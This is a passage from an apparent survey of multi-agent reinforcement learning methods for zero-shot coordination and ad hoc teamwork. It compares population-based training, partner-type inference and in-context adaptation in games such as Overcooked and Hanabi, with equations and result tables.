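The trained agent is a best response to the mixture of partners, which may be a poor response to some of them. Suppose a population has ten cooks, nine of whom circulate clockwise and one counterclockwise. Agent A always goes clockwise and scores 200 with each of the nine and 0 with the tenth, for an average of 180. Agent B loses time by waiting to see which way its partner turns, but scores 170 with all ten. Training for the highest average score therefore favors A, and that average does not show that A fails completely with one partner.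 If new partners are evenly split between the two directions, A will average 100 and B will still score 170.

The make-up of the population therefore matters as much as its size. Adding four more counterclockwise cooks would cut A's average to about 129 and give B the higher average. A designer could maximise the worst score instead, which favours B even without the extra cooks. But then a single partner that blocks the corridor all game would keep every agent's worst score at zero, so training could not improve it.

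### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in 2021. It gets its variety from chance and from differences in skill:

1. Train several agents separately by ordinary self-play, each from a different random seed.
2. Save a copy of each agent at several points during its training. These copies are called checkpoints.
3. Freeze all the checkpoints, and train a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game.

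For example, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran FCP with ten seeds and saved each agent after 10, 20 and 30 million steps, which gave 30 partners. The early checkpoints are clumsy and may leave a finished soup in the pot. An agent trained only with a skilled copy of itself may never have seen this happen, but an FCP agent has to learn to deal with it.

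Lucas and Allen point out that FCP relies on a varied population but has no way to measure or ensure variety, as its creators acknowledged. If all ten seeds learn to circulate clockwise, the 30 partners represent one convention at three skill levels.

### Bonuses for difference

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) encourages variety while the partners are learning. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the partners maximise

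$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the game's reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The average policy $\bar{\pi}$ gives each action its mean probability across the population, and $H$ is the entropy, the measure of randomness from the section on Other-Play. If one driver always keeps left and another always keeps right, the average policy gives each side probability 1/2, and its entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If both always keep left, the entropy is 0.

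This bonus has a weakness, which is visible when the entropy is split into two parts. For $n$ partners,

$$H(\bar{\pi}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \bar{\pi})$$

$H(\pi_i)$ measures how random partner $i$ is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the partner is from the average. Two drivers who each toss a coin have the same score of 0.69 as the pair with fixed and opposite habits, although the coin-tossers have no conventions for an agent to learn from.

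Another method, Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), trains partners to make their whole trajectories, the sequences of what happens in a game, as different as possible. It then trains a best response to all of them. According to Lucas and Allen, the method needed so much computation that its creators had to change the rules of Hanabi to test it on the game.

### When differences in behaviour don't matter

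Partners can behave very differently and still need the same response. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Button Game, a variant of the cat-or-dog game. Alice sees the animal and presses any one of $N$ buttons. If she presses button $a$, lamp $2a$ lights up for a cat and lamp $2a + 1$ for a dog. Bob sees the lamp and names the animal. He doesn't need to know which button Alice likes, because even lamps always mean "cat" and odd lamps always mean "dog".

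A population of Alices who each prefer a different button would score very high on a measure of behavioural variety, even though the same response from Bob is best for all of them. Ten pairs of agents trained by self-play still failed with each other's partners, because each Bob had learned about only the few lamps that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. Training with a varied population would also have helped, but only by showing Bob more lamps.

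Other methods search for partners that need different responses. Jing and colleagues used three of these methods, along with FCP, to make the training partners for their benchmark. One, BRDiv, optimises a measure of how much the partners' best responses differ. A related method, L-BRDiv, aims for a minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. This set has one member for Bob in the Button Game ("read whether the lamp is odd or even") and two for the two cars ("keep left" and "keep right").

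If two partners each score badly with the agent trained for the other, they may need different responses. But a partner can also score badly with strangers because it sabotages them. For example, a cook might open every game with a step to the left and then refuse to serve soup unless the other cook copies it. An agent would learn nothing useful from this cook except to copy the step. CoMeDi, the third method, discourages sabotage with "mixed play", in which some training games begin from positions that mismatched pairs have reached, and a matched pair must score well from there. A cook who stops working after a mismatched opening would lose points in these games.

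### Generated partners and random mistakes

A designer can also train a model that produces new partners. GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation) uses recorded games to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each partner's behaviour into a short list of numbers (16 in Kang and colleagues' tests) and learns to reconstruct the behaviour from it. Drawing new lists at random produces partners that were not in the recordings, and the new agent trains with these partners.

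The generated partners can fill gaps between the recorded ones, for example with a cook whose speed is between those of two recorded cooks. Conventions are harder to blend, because combining a driver who keeps left with one who keeps right produces a driver who uses the middle of the road, which no real partner does.

Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T) needs neither a population nor recordings. The agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random:

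$$\pi_{\text{partner}} = (1 - \epsilon)\,\pi + \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}}$$

Kang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3, so the partner made a random move 30 per cent of the time. E3T also trains a network to predict the partner's next action and gives the prediction to the agent.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, arrived at a similar method by asking why some pairs of Hanabi agents do so much better than others. Let $\pi$ be an agent, $\pi_p$ its training partner and $\pi_o$ the partner it meets in a test. They recorded games between $\pi$ and $\pi_o$ and counted how often $\pi_p$ would have made the same move as $\pi_o$:

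$$S_\pi(\pi_o, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi, \pi_o)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_o(\tau) = \pi_p(\tau)\}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the moves match and 0 when they don't. Yu and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three self-play algorithms (IQL, VDN and SAD), then paired each of the 30 agents with itself and with every other agent. The correlation between similarity and score was 0.874 for IQL agents and 0.905 for SAD agents, with VDN in between. Agents tended to score higher with partners that acted more like the one they had trained with.

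This does not show what goes wrong with dissimilar partners. A partner that acts differently may follow an incompatible convention or create situations the agent has never practised handling.

To make their agents more robust, Yu and colleagues let them train normally for 400 rounds. For the last 100 rounds they replaced a fifth of the partner's moves with random legal ones. The average scores with separately trained partners were:

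| Algorithm | Same algorithm: normal | With random moves | Other algorithms: normal | With random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 15.72 | 12.39 | 13.25 |
| VDN | 7.70 | 11.38 | 9.97 | 12.14 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 14.70 | 11.32 | 13.19 |

SAD's small gain in the same-algorithm scores could be due to chance, since the standard errors for those scores are roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The gains in the other-algorithm scores are clearer, with standard errors of about 0.2. Yu and colleagues also tried replacing the partner's move with the worst alternative or the second-best one, but random moves worked best.

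Random mistakes do not add new conventions, so the improvement must have another cause. The mistakes may have led the agents into unfamiliar situations that they learned to handle. The mistakes also make a partner's signals less reliable, which discourages private codes, much as a large entropy bonus does.

### How Any-Play creates styles of play

In Any-Play, Lucas and Allen train one partner to play in many recognisably different ways. They adapted the idea from Diversity Is All You Need, a method that teaches a single agent a set of distinct skills without any reward from a task. Any-Play keeps the task's reward and divides the work between two agents, a "specialiser" that varies its style and an "accommodator" that learns to cope. Training proceeds as follows:

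1. At the start of each game, the program draws a style number $z$ from 1 to $N$, with equal probabilities, and shows it only to the specialiser.
2. The two agents play the game. At each step, a network attached to the accommodator assigns a probability $q(z \mid o)$ to each style, based on what the accommodator has observed so far, $o$.
3. Both agents receive the game's reward plus a bonus for a good guess:

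$$R_{\text{Any-Play}} = R_{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid o)$$

4. The program updates the guessing network to predict $z$ better, and both agents to earn more.

The style numbers have no meaning at first. The specialiser can earn more of the bonus by acting differently for each number, and the game's reward encourages it to play well in every style. The accommodator therefore practises with $N$ ways of playing, all produced by one network. After training, Lucas and Allen discard the specialiser and test only the accommodator.

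The bonus is really a penalty that shrinks as the guesses improve. With four styles and no idea which is in use, the accommodator gives the true one a probability of 0.25, and $\log q$ is −1.39. If it becomes 90 per cent sure of the right style, $\log q$ rises to −0.11. (The published pseudocode has the sign the wrong way round, so it would reward bad guesses. The equations and the explanation in the text agree on the version above.)

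The weight $\lambda$ needs careful tuning. Lucas and Allen restarted training with a higher value if the guesses did not improve in the first few rounds, and with a lower value if the game score did not rise.

They first tried the method on the cat-or-dog game, training ten pairs for each number of styles from one to six. With one style there is nothing to guess, and the agents learned arbitrary codes as in ordinary self-play. With four styles, every accommodator worked with every other team's Player 1 as well as the game allows, scoring 5. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs still failed.

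Four styles work because Player 1 has exactly four actions: send 0, send 1, lift the curtain or give up. Lucas and Allen set $\lambda$ so high that revealing the style mattered more than winning. Player 1 therefore used one action for each style, and its message contained no information about the animal. Player 2 learned to guess only when it could see the animal. With fewer styles, Player 1 can use the spare actions for a private code.

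This result depends on the number of styles matching the number of actions, which would rarely happen in a larger game. Results in Hanabi were less sensitive to the number of styles. Lucas and Allen used 16 or 64 styles for the agents in their tournament, depending on the network, and several other values also improved on ordinary SAD.

Like other measures of behavioural variety, the bonus can reward differences that don't affect cooperation. A specialiser in Overcooked could reveal its style by pausing for one, two or three steps at the start and then cook the same way every time. The accommodator would guess the style perfectly but learn only one way to cooperate. The two agents also learn together, so they can develop private codes within a style, which a frozen population can't do.

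### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

Training with many partners also exposes an agent to many situations, so the benefit could come from the variety of partners or the variety of situations. Gessler and colleagues tried to separate the two in the original Overcooked. They argue that a score can drop with a new partner because one agent never learned the task well, because the pair gets into situations that an agent has not practised, or because the agents follow incompatible conventions. They regard only the last as a true coordination problem.

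One experiment compared ten agents trained by ordinary self-play with ten trained by self-play from varied starting states. The second group trained in ten rounds. At the start of each round, every pair of agents in that group played some games together, and the program saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained only with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

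| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, scores did not drop in cross-play. In the other three, training from varied starting states raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points and eliminated complete failures. Since no agent had trained with a different partner, Gessler and colleagues conclude that the drops came largely from unfamiliar states and that the original game is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

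They also say that their method "nearly" closes the gap between self-play and cross-play in all five kitchens. It does in Forced Coordination, but gaps of 71 points remain in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit. The agents may therefore still have some incompatible habits, such as which way to walk round the ring. The ten agents also trained on situations from one another's games, including games with the partners they would meet in the test. Companies that train agents separately could not do this, so the experiment is more useful as a diagnosis than as a training method.

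Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which practising more situations should not be enough. Each cook sees only the area around it, and the team must cook a randomly chosen recipe that only some positions reveal. A correct delivery earns 20 points, and a wrong one can lose 20. They designed three kinds of kitchen, with a simple and a harder version of each:

- In Grounded Coordination, one cook sees the recipe and the other prepares the food. The first cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to both.
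- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. A cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

The table gives average cross-play scores for ten agents per method:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | FCP |
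|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Ordinary self-play agents scored between 145 and 194 with their own copies in the five kitchens where the paper reports this score. With varied starts, agents still did badly with partners they hadn't trained with in the first four kitchens, which is good evidence that these kitchens contain conventions that more self-play can't fix. Ordinary agents often signalled the recipe by placing an ingredient on a certain counter, and a partner from another training run either stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish.

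FCP had the highest cross-play score in those same four kitchens, so training with different partners seems to help here. But the benefit was small. A score of 46 equals little more than two correct deliveries, and scores varied so widely between pairs that the ranking is uncertain. FCP agents also did poorly with copies of themselves, scoring between 22 and 95 across the six kitchens. Gessler and colleagues note that their FCP population was small and that a larger one might have done better.

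### One partner in very many kitchens

Jha and colleagues went further and removed partner variety altogether. In Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), an agent trains only with its own copy, but the layout changes from game to game. If $m$ is a layout drawn from a large set $\mathcal{M}$, and $J_m$ is the return in that layout, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J_m(\pi, \pi)\right]$$

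The first test was a small game where two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players, so self-play agents learn arbitrary habits such as "red goes up". CEC agents trained with the players and squares in random places and never saw the fixed version. They still scored 0.931 there with partners from other training runs, compared with 0.955 for a player that responds perfectly. FCP did better than self-play in the fixed version but failed when the squares moved.

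For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and randomly places pots, onions, plates and serving counters, while ensuring the cooks can still complete the task. It can produce about $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. They kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training and compared CEC with ordinary self-play, FCP and E3T, which they trained separately on each of those kitchens. Each method had six seeds and 3 billion training steps.

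In the standard kitchens, CEC had a higher average cross-play score than all three, even though it was the only one not trained in them. Training CEC for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen raised its score there but made it perform worse in new kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero.

We can learn little about partner variety from the zeros, because FCP and E3T had practised in only one kitchen. A fairer test would train FCP across many kitchens too, but Jha and colleagues did not combine variety in partners with variety in kitchens. The result in the standard kitchens is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn to work with separately trained partners without training with any. This fits Gessler and colleagues' explanation, since an agent that has cooked in many kitchens has practised recovering from many situations.

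Changing the layout may also discourage some conventions. A rule such as "leave onions on the third counter" is useless when the counters move, but "walk clockwise" still works in most kitchens, and all the runs might have learned it. To check for this, Jha and colleagues paired agents from different methods and used the scores to simulate a population in which a method spreads when it does better than average. The population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version, so CEC's success does not depend only on habits its own runs share. In all the tests, both cooks could see the whole kitchen, so the results don't show whether CEC would help when one cook has to tell the other the recipe.

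### State blocking

The name State-Blocked Coordination (SBC) suggests that Kang and colleagues' 2026 method changes the game's states. In fact the kitchen stays the same, and the method uses blocked states to create different partners. During training, a partner pays a penalty for coming near certain states, so it has to find another way to do the job. With a set of blocked states $\tilde{S}$, its reward is

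$$\tilde{R}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{S}} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, a cook that must avoid the top corridor learns to use the bottom one.

Two policies train side by side. The partner policy receives information about which states are blocked and learns to play well with a copy of itself while avoiding them. The main agent doesn't receive this information and earns the normal reward. It plays half its games with a copy of itself and half with the partner policy.

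Some states are essential, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, and blocking them would produce useless partners. The program therefore estimates how much blocking each state reduces expected reward, $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to $\exp(-\beta \Delta V(\tilde{s}))$. Early in training $\beta$ is 0 and all states are equally likely to be chosen. By the end $\beta$ is 1, and a state is about 20 times as likely to be chosen if blocking it loses no reward as if blocking it loses 3 points. SBC also uses E3T's random moves and its prediction of the partner's next action.

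Kang and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked and in a game where four agents start at the centre of a small grid and must cover four goals. The agents can divide the goals among themselves in 4! = 24 ways. These are the average cross-play scores over ten seeds:

| Method | Four goals | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 77 | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
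| FCP | 236 | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 128 | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 131 | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| GAMMA | 146 | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| CEC | – | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| SBC | 957 | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

In the game with four goals, all the methods scored above 940 when paired with copies of themselves, but only SBC came close to that with partners it hadn't trained with. FCP beat MEP in every column, although MEP has an explicit bonus for variety. This comparison is uneven because FCP had 30 training partners and MEP had 4.

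When Kang and colleagues removed the blocked partners from SBC's training, its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. This matched E3T's score because what remained of SBC was mostly E3T. Removing the games SBC played with a copy of itself instead lowered the score to 69. Partners that purposefully took a different route therefore helped far more than partners that made random mistakes, which supports the explanation that variety among partners improves coordination. But a cook who takes a different route also leads its partner into new situations, so exposure to those situations could also explain the result.

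Several details of the comparison favour SBC. Kang and colleagues chose its penalty and number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using cross-play results from those same kitchens. They also report much weaker results for CEC than Jha and colleagues do. In their tests, CEC averages 156 across all five standard kitchens and FCP averages 224, the reverse of the earlier ranking. Their settings list five environments for CEC, and it is unclear whether this means five fixed kitchens or the five sets of walls that the generator starts from. However, SBC needed only about two and a half hours of training per kitchen, while a CEC run covering all of them took 44 hours.

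Kang and colleagues did not compare SBC with Gessler and colleagues' varied starting states, which would have tested more directly whether the partners or the situations matter. We can't tell from the published scores either, because differences in how the two groups trained their agents may affect the scores more than the choice between these methods does. In Forced Coordination, ordinary self-play averaged 138 with unfamiliar partners in Gessler and colleagues' experiment and 10 in Kang and colleagues'.

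## Adapting to a partner during play

Population training usually produces one agent that does well on average over many partners. An agent can do better than that average if it works out during the game which kind of partner it has. The cook in the last section did a very simple version of this when it waited to see which way its partner would turn.

### A library of partner types

In the classic method for ad hoc teamwork, the designer gives the agent a library of partner types, each of which is a policy. Mirsky and colleagues describe three sources for these libraries: human experts, recorded behaviour and reinforcement learning. Researchers built one library from many students' submissions for an assignment.

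The agent starts with a probability for each type, often the same for all of them, and updates these after every move its partner makes. Let $p_t(\theta)$ be the probability of type $\theta$ before the move, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ the probability that this type would take action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, p_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid s_t)\, p_t(\theta')}$$

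Suppose a cook's partner is either a "fetcher" or a "server", and both are equally likely at first. When the pot needs an onion, a fetcher goes to get one with probability 0.8 and a server with probability 0.3. If the partner fetches an onion three times in a row, the probability that it is a fetcher is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{0.256}{0.2695} \approx 0.95$$

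It was 0.73 after the first onion and 0.88 after the second.

The agent then has to act on these probabilities. It can choose the action with the highest expected value over all the types:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta p_t(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s_t, a)$$

Here $Q_\theta(s_t, a)$ is the agent's expected total reward from action $a$ if its partner is of type $\theta$. Suppose fetching a plate is worth 10 points with a fetcher and 2 with a server, while fetching an onion is worth 4 and 9. If both types are equally likely, fetching the onion is better, with 6.5 expected points against 6 for the plate. After the partner has fetched one onion, fetching the plate is better, with about 7.8 expected points against 5.4.

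Many agents estimate these values by simulating how the game might continue, drawing the partner's moves from the library. Others store a ready-made policy for each type and switch to the one that fits best. Mirsky and colleagues note that ready-made policies work better for very large tasks, while simulation suits teams whose mix of types is new.

Sometimes the agent cannot see its partner's moves at all. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, built an agent for teammates who are working on one of several possible tasks. The agent doesn't know which task it is. It sees only part of the situation and receives no reward signal, but for each task $k$ it has a model of how the situation changes when competent teammates work on it. After taking action $a$ and observing $z$, it updates the probability of each task:

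$$p_{t+1}(k) \propto p_t(k) \sum_{x, y} b_k(x)\, P_k(y \mid x, a)\, O_k(z \mid y, a)$$

The belief $b_k(x)$ is the probability that the hidden state is $x$ if the task is $k$. $P_k$ gives the probability of moving to state $y$, accounting for the teammates' likely moves, and $O_k$ gives the probability of then observing $z$. A task becomes more probable when the observation was likely under its model.

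To choose a move, the agent mixes the policies for the possible tasks, weighting each by its task's probability. If helping on the left and helping on the right are about equally probable, the agent may therefore step one way and then the other. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the agent in Overcooked and in two versions of Pursuit, a game in which a team chases prey across a grid. They report that it could pick the right task from a large library and finish in close to the best possible time.

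### Where type inference breaks

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types in the library, even if none of them fits the partner, so an agent can become more certain of a wrong type as it sees more evidence. Suppose the partner is neither a fetcher nor a server and fetches an onion half the time. After the partner has fetched 50 onions in 100 opportunities, the agent calculates odds of about 800,000 to 1 in favor of the partner being a server.

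The method also assumes that the partner's type stays the same. If a fetcher brings ten onions in a row, the odds in favour of "fetcher" reach about 18,000 to 1. If the partner then starts behaving like a server, the odds take about 17 more observations on average to return to even. An agent can forget old evidence faster, but it will then be less sure about partners that never change.

The agent also must act before it has any evidence about its partner, which matters most when early mistakes are serious. For example, when two self-driving cars meet on an unmarked road, each learns which side the other keeps to only when they are about to collide.

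Finally, some actions give no evidence of the partner's type. If fetchers and servers both begin every game by picking up an onion, seeing a partner do so is equally likely under either type and leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. Seeing more such actions does not help, so an agent that only watches may never learn which type its partner is.

### Learning to infer the partner

Learned agents do not need a library that somebody has written down. A recurrent agent has a memory, a list of numbers that its network updates at every step:

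$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation. If the agent trains with some cooks that circulate clockwise and others that circulate counterclockwise, it gets more reward when its memory records which way the current cook is going. Training can therefore teach it to infer the partner's habits without defining explicit types of partner.

In practice, an agent trained with a population of partners often does not learn to adapt to each one. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that such an agent tends to settle on one style that works tolerably with everyone, because this is easier to learn than several strategies and a way to choose between them. The paper illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, for 1 point if he is right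 and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. He then learns the true number, so he could work out Alice's code within a few rounds. A single Bob trained with all the Alices did about as well as a method that chose among specialist Bobs when the training population was small, but fell behind as the population grew.

The method, called TBS, works as follows in Overcooked:

1. Ten partners train with different random bonuses for events in the kitchen, so they develop different habits.
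2. The program measures how similar two training pairs are by swapping their members. If pairs A and B each score 200 on their own and both mixed pairs score 100, the similarity is (100 + 100) / (200 + 200) = 0.5.
3. It groups similar partners together and trains one specialist for each group.
4. It trains networks to predict a cook's intentions from a list of 44, such as picking up an onion from the pile. Each group has its own network, and a general network learns from all the groups.
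5. During a game, it finds the group whose network agrees most closely with the general one and plays that group's specialist.

TBS starts each game with a randomly chosen specialist because it has not yet seen the partner act. In tests with ten new partners, it matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when both cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In a further test in Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the number of training partners grew from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more.

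One of the comparison methods chose its specialist with a Bayesian update much like the one above. It picked the same action as the partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, but its average score was lower, perhaps because a few actions matter far more than the rest.

Inference about a partner is harder when the partner is out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave a recurrent agent a second memory just for its partner. The agent uses this memory to predict where the partner is, what it will do next and what it tends to do in the long run. Training corrects these predictions using the partner's actual positions and actions, but during play the agent has only its own observations.

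The table compares this method, PIP, with FCP and with the best of six alternatives in each layout. The 12 partner agents were not used to train any of the methods.

| Layout | FCP | Best alternative | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 141.6 | 165.5 | 249.0 |
| Hallway | 57.1 | 61.5 | 78.1 |
| Forced Coordination | 21.9 | 24.0 | 25.4 |
| Ring | 48.3 | 77.3 | 125.8 |

The gains are large in Open and Ring. In Forced Coordination, PIP's lead is much smaller than its standard error of 8.9. Yang and colleagues also improved the model that generates training partners, so the gains can't be attributed to the second memory alone.

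### Acting in order to learn

An agent can also test its partner. Suppose two players get 1 point per round if both choose A, 2 points if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. They play 20 rounds, and the partner is currently choosing A. An agent that matches its partner's choice earns 20 points.

Now suppose the agent plays B for three rounds to see whether the partner will switch, and gives up if it does not. It earns nothing in those three rounds. If the partner can switch, the remaining 17 rounds are worth 34 points, and if it cannot, they are worth 17. With a probability $q$ that the partner can switch, the expected total is

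$$17 + 17q$$

This is more than 20 when $q$ is above 3/17, or about 0.18. In a game of only five rounds, the same test would always lower the agent's score, from 5 points to at most 4.

Some early work on leading a teammate assumed that the agent already knew how the teammate would respond. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) train an agent that has to find this out. They argue that ordinary population training teaches an agent to follow, since each partner in the population sticks to one convention. Such an agent will go along with a partner's poor convention even when the partner is capable of a better one.

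ConventionPlay trains an agent with partners that each know only some of the possible conventions. It first trains a set of partners by self-play and uses their cross-play matrix to group them by convention. It then trains a second set, each of which learns to work with a random subset of those conventions, more than one but never all. The final agent trains with both sets, so it meets some partners that never switch conventions and others that switch if it leads them to one they know.

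Sriraman and colleagues tested the agent in three tasks. In one, players match actions over 20 rounds. In another, players must meet at one of six landmarks without knowing which one the other prefers. In the third, a manufacturing task called Task-Relay, two agents can build an object in five ways. The table gives average scores when every convention has a different value. FCP and CoMeDi are the population methods from the last section. The k-level column gives scores for the method by Cui and colleagues, which trains five levels and a best response to them.

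| Task and partners | FCP | k-level | CoMeDi | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fixed | 37.4 | 37.2 | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| Matching, adaptable | 24.0 | 25.7 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks, fixed | 56.5 | 54.3 | 16.6 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks, adaptable | 53.7 | 53.1 | 21.0 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, fixed | 38.9 | 44.3 | 16.8 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, adaptable | 14.5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 53.7 |

With adaptable partners, ConventionPlay performs best in all three tasks. The differences are largest in Task-Relay because two followers can get stuck there, each waiting for the other to commit to a plan.

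Testing the partner can also lower an agent's score. In the matching game, Sriraman and colleagues paired each agent with a partner fixed on the least valuable convention. Most of the other agents adopted that convention within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay kept trying other conventions for three to six rounds. They put the loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5 per cent. The loss is larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differ in value. There, ConventionPlay scores 74.3 and the best of the other agents scores 81.3.

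Coordination can be difficult in the matching game even though all the conventions are equally good, contrary to the paper's claim that such cases pose little difficulty. FCP scores 95.2 with fixed partners but only 65.9 with adaptable ones, while ConventionPlay scores 94.4 and 85.5, respectively. Two agents that both try to follow can have trouble agreeing on a convention.

### Estimating what a partner can do

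Most of the agents described so far keep no information about their partner after the game ends. Two earlier methods use previous games with the partner: PECAN to estimate the partner's skill level, and PALM to adjust a compact description of the partner's policy. Both apply what they learn to the same task as in those games.

A household robot would benefit from knowing things about its partner that hold across tasks. For example, someone who cannot lift heavy objects has that limit both when tidying the bedroom and when setting the table. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) represents a partner as a list of abilities, each marked 1 or 0. After every task, the program draws 500 lists at random. For each list, it plans how the team would have done the task if the partner had those abilities, and it keeps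 the list if the plan closely resembles what happened. If it keeps 40 lists and 10 of them include "can chop", the estimate for chopping is 0.25, and the robot plans the next task on the assumption that its partner can't chop.

The first test was in a simulated flat, where a robot and a simulated person put away household objects. The person had up to 20 abilities and corrected the robot whenever its next move conflicted with the person's plan. Over five tasks, the share of corrected moves fell from about 75 per cent to below 30 per cent with a highly capable person, and to below 5 per cent with one who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom.

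The method improved coordination less in Overcooked. After five tasks, the robot misjudged 18 to 20 per cent of its partner's ten abilities, and it assigned fewer jobs that its partner couldn't do. But the share of corrected moves hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. A cook who can both chop and serve may prefer one of those jobs, and a list of abilities doesn't show which.

People's behaviour was even harder to interpret. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games in which 15 people played under artificial restrictions, such as being unable to touch vegetables. The program usually kept fewer than ten lists per task, because people rarely acted as the planner predicted. A second version compares the person's behaviour with up to 50 plans for each list instead of one. This reduced the error for the three sets of restrictions from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39 and from 0.46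 to 0.27.

These errors are still large. A player who can't handle the three vegetables lacks three of the ten abilities, as does a player who can't handle the two plates or deliver. A robot that assumed both players could do everything would have an error of 0.30, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for the improved method. The test also used recorded games, so it doesn't show whether better estimates would have improved the cooking.

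The method relies on the partner to correct the robot's mistakes. If the partner cannot correct them, the result might be a record of failed moves that is of little use for judging the partner's abilities.

### Familiar kinds of partner and new ones

A test partner can be new to an agent but still resemble the partners the agent trained with. The ten test partners for TBS came from a separate set of training runs, but they developed their habits through random bonuses, as the training partners did. Many of ConventionPlay's adaptable test partners were produced by the same procedure as its training partners. Sriraman and colleagues also tested hand-written partners and found a similar pattern, which is better evidence. However, those partners still chose among conventions that the task makes easy to identify, such as which landmark to meet at.

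Jing and colleagues' benchmark is a harder test, in which agents learn alongside partners trained by reinforcement learning and then play with hand-written ones. They studied in-context reinforcement learning, where a network uses a record of its recent games to choose better actions. Its weights don't change after training, so any improvement has to come from the record.

Jing and colleagues compared two ways of training such a network. Algorithm Distillation trains it on the complete histories of other agents as they improved from random to skilled play with each of 80 partners. By learning to predict the next action in these histories, the network should also learn how to improve. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from examples of how a partner behaves. After removing the poorer histories, Jing and colleagues had about 150 million steps of data.

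Each network then played 100 games in a row with the same partner, which never changed its policy. If the networks were adapting, their scores should have risen, but the scores stayed flat. The average of the last 20 games was almost the same as that of the first 20.

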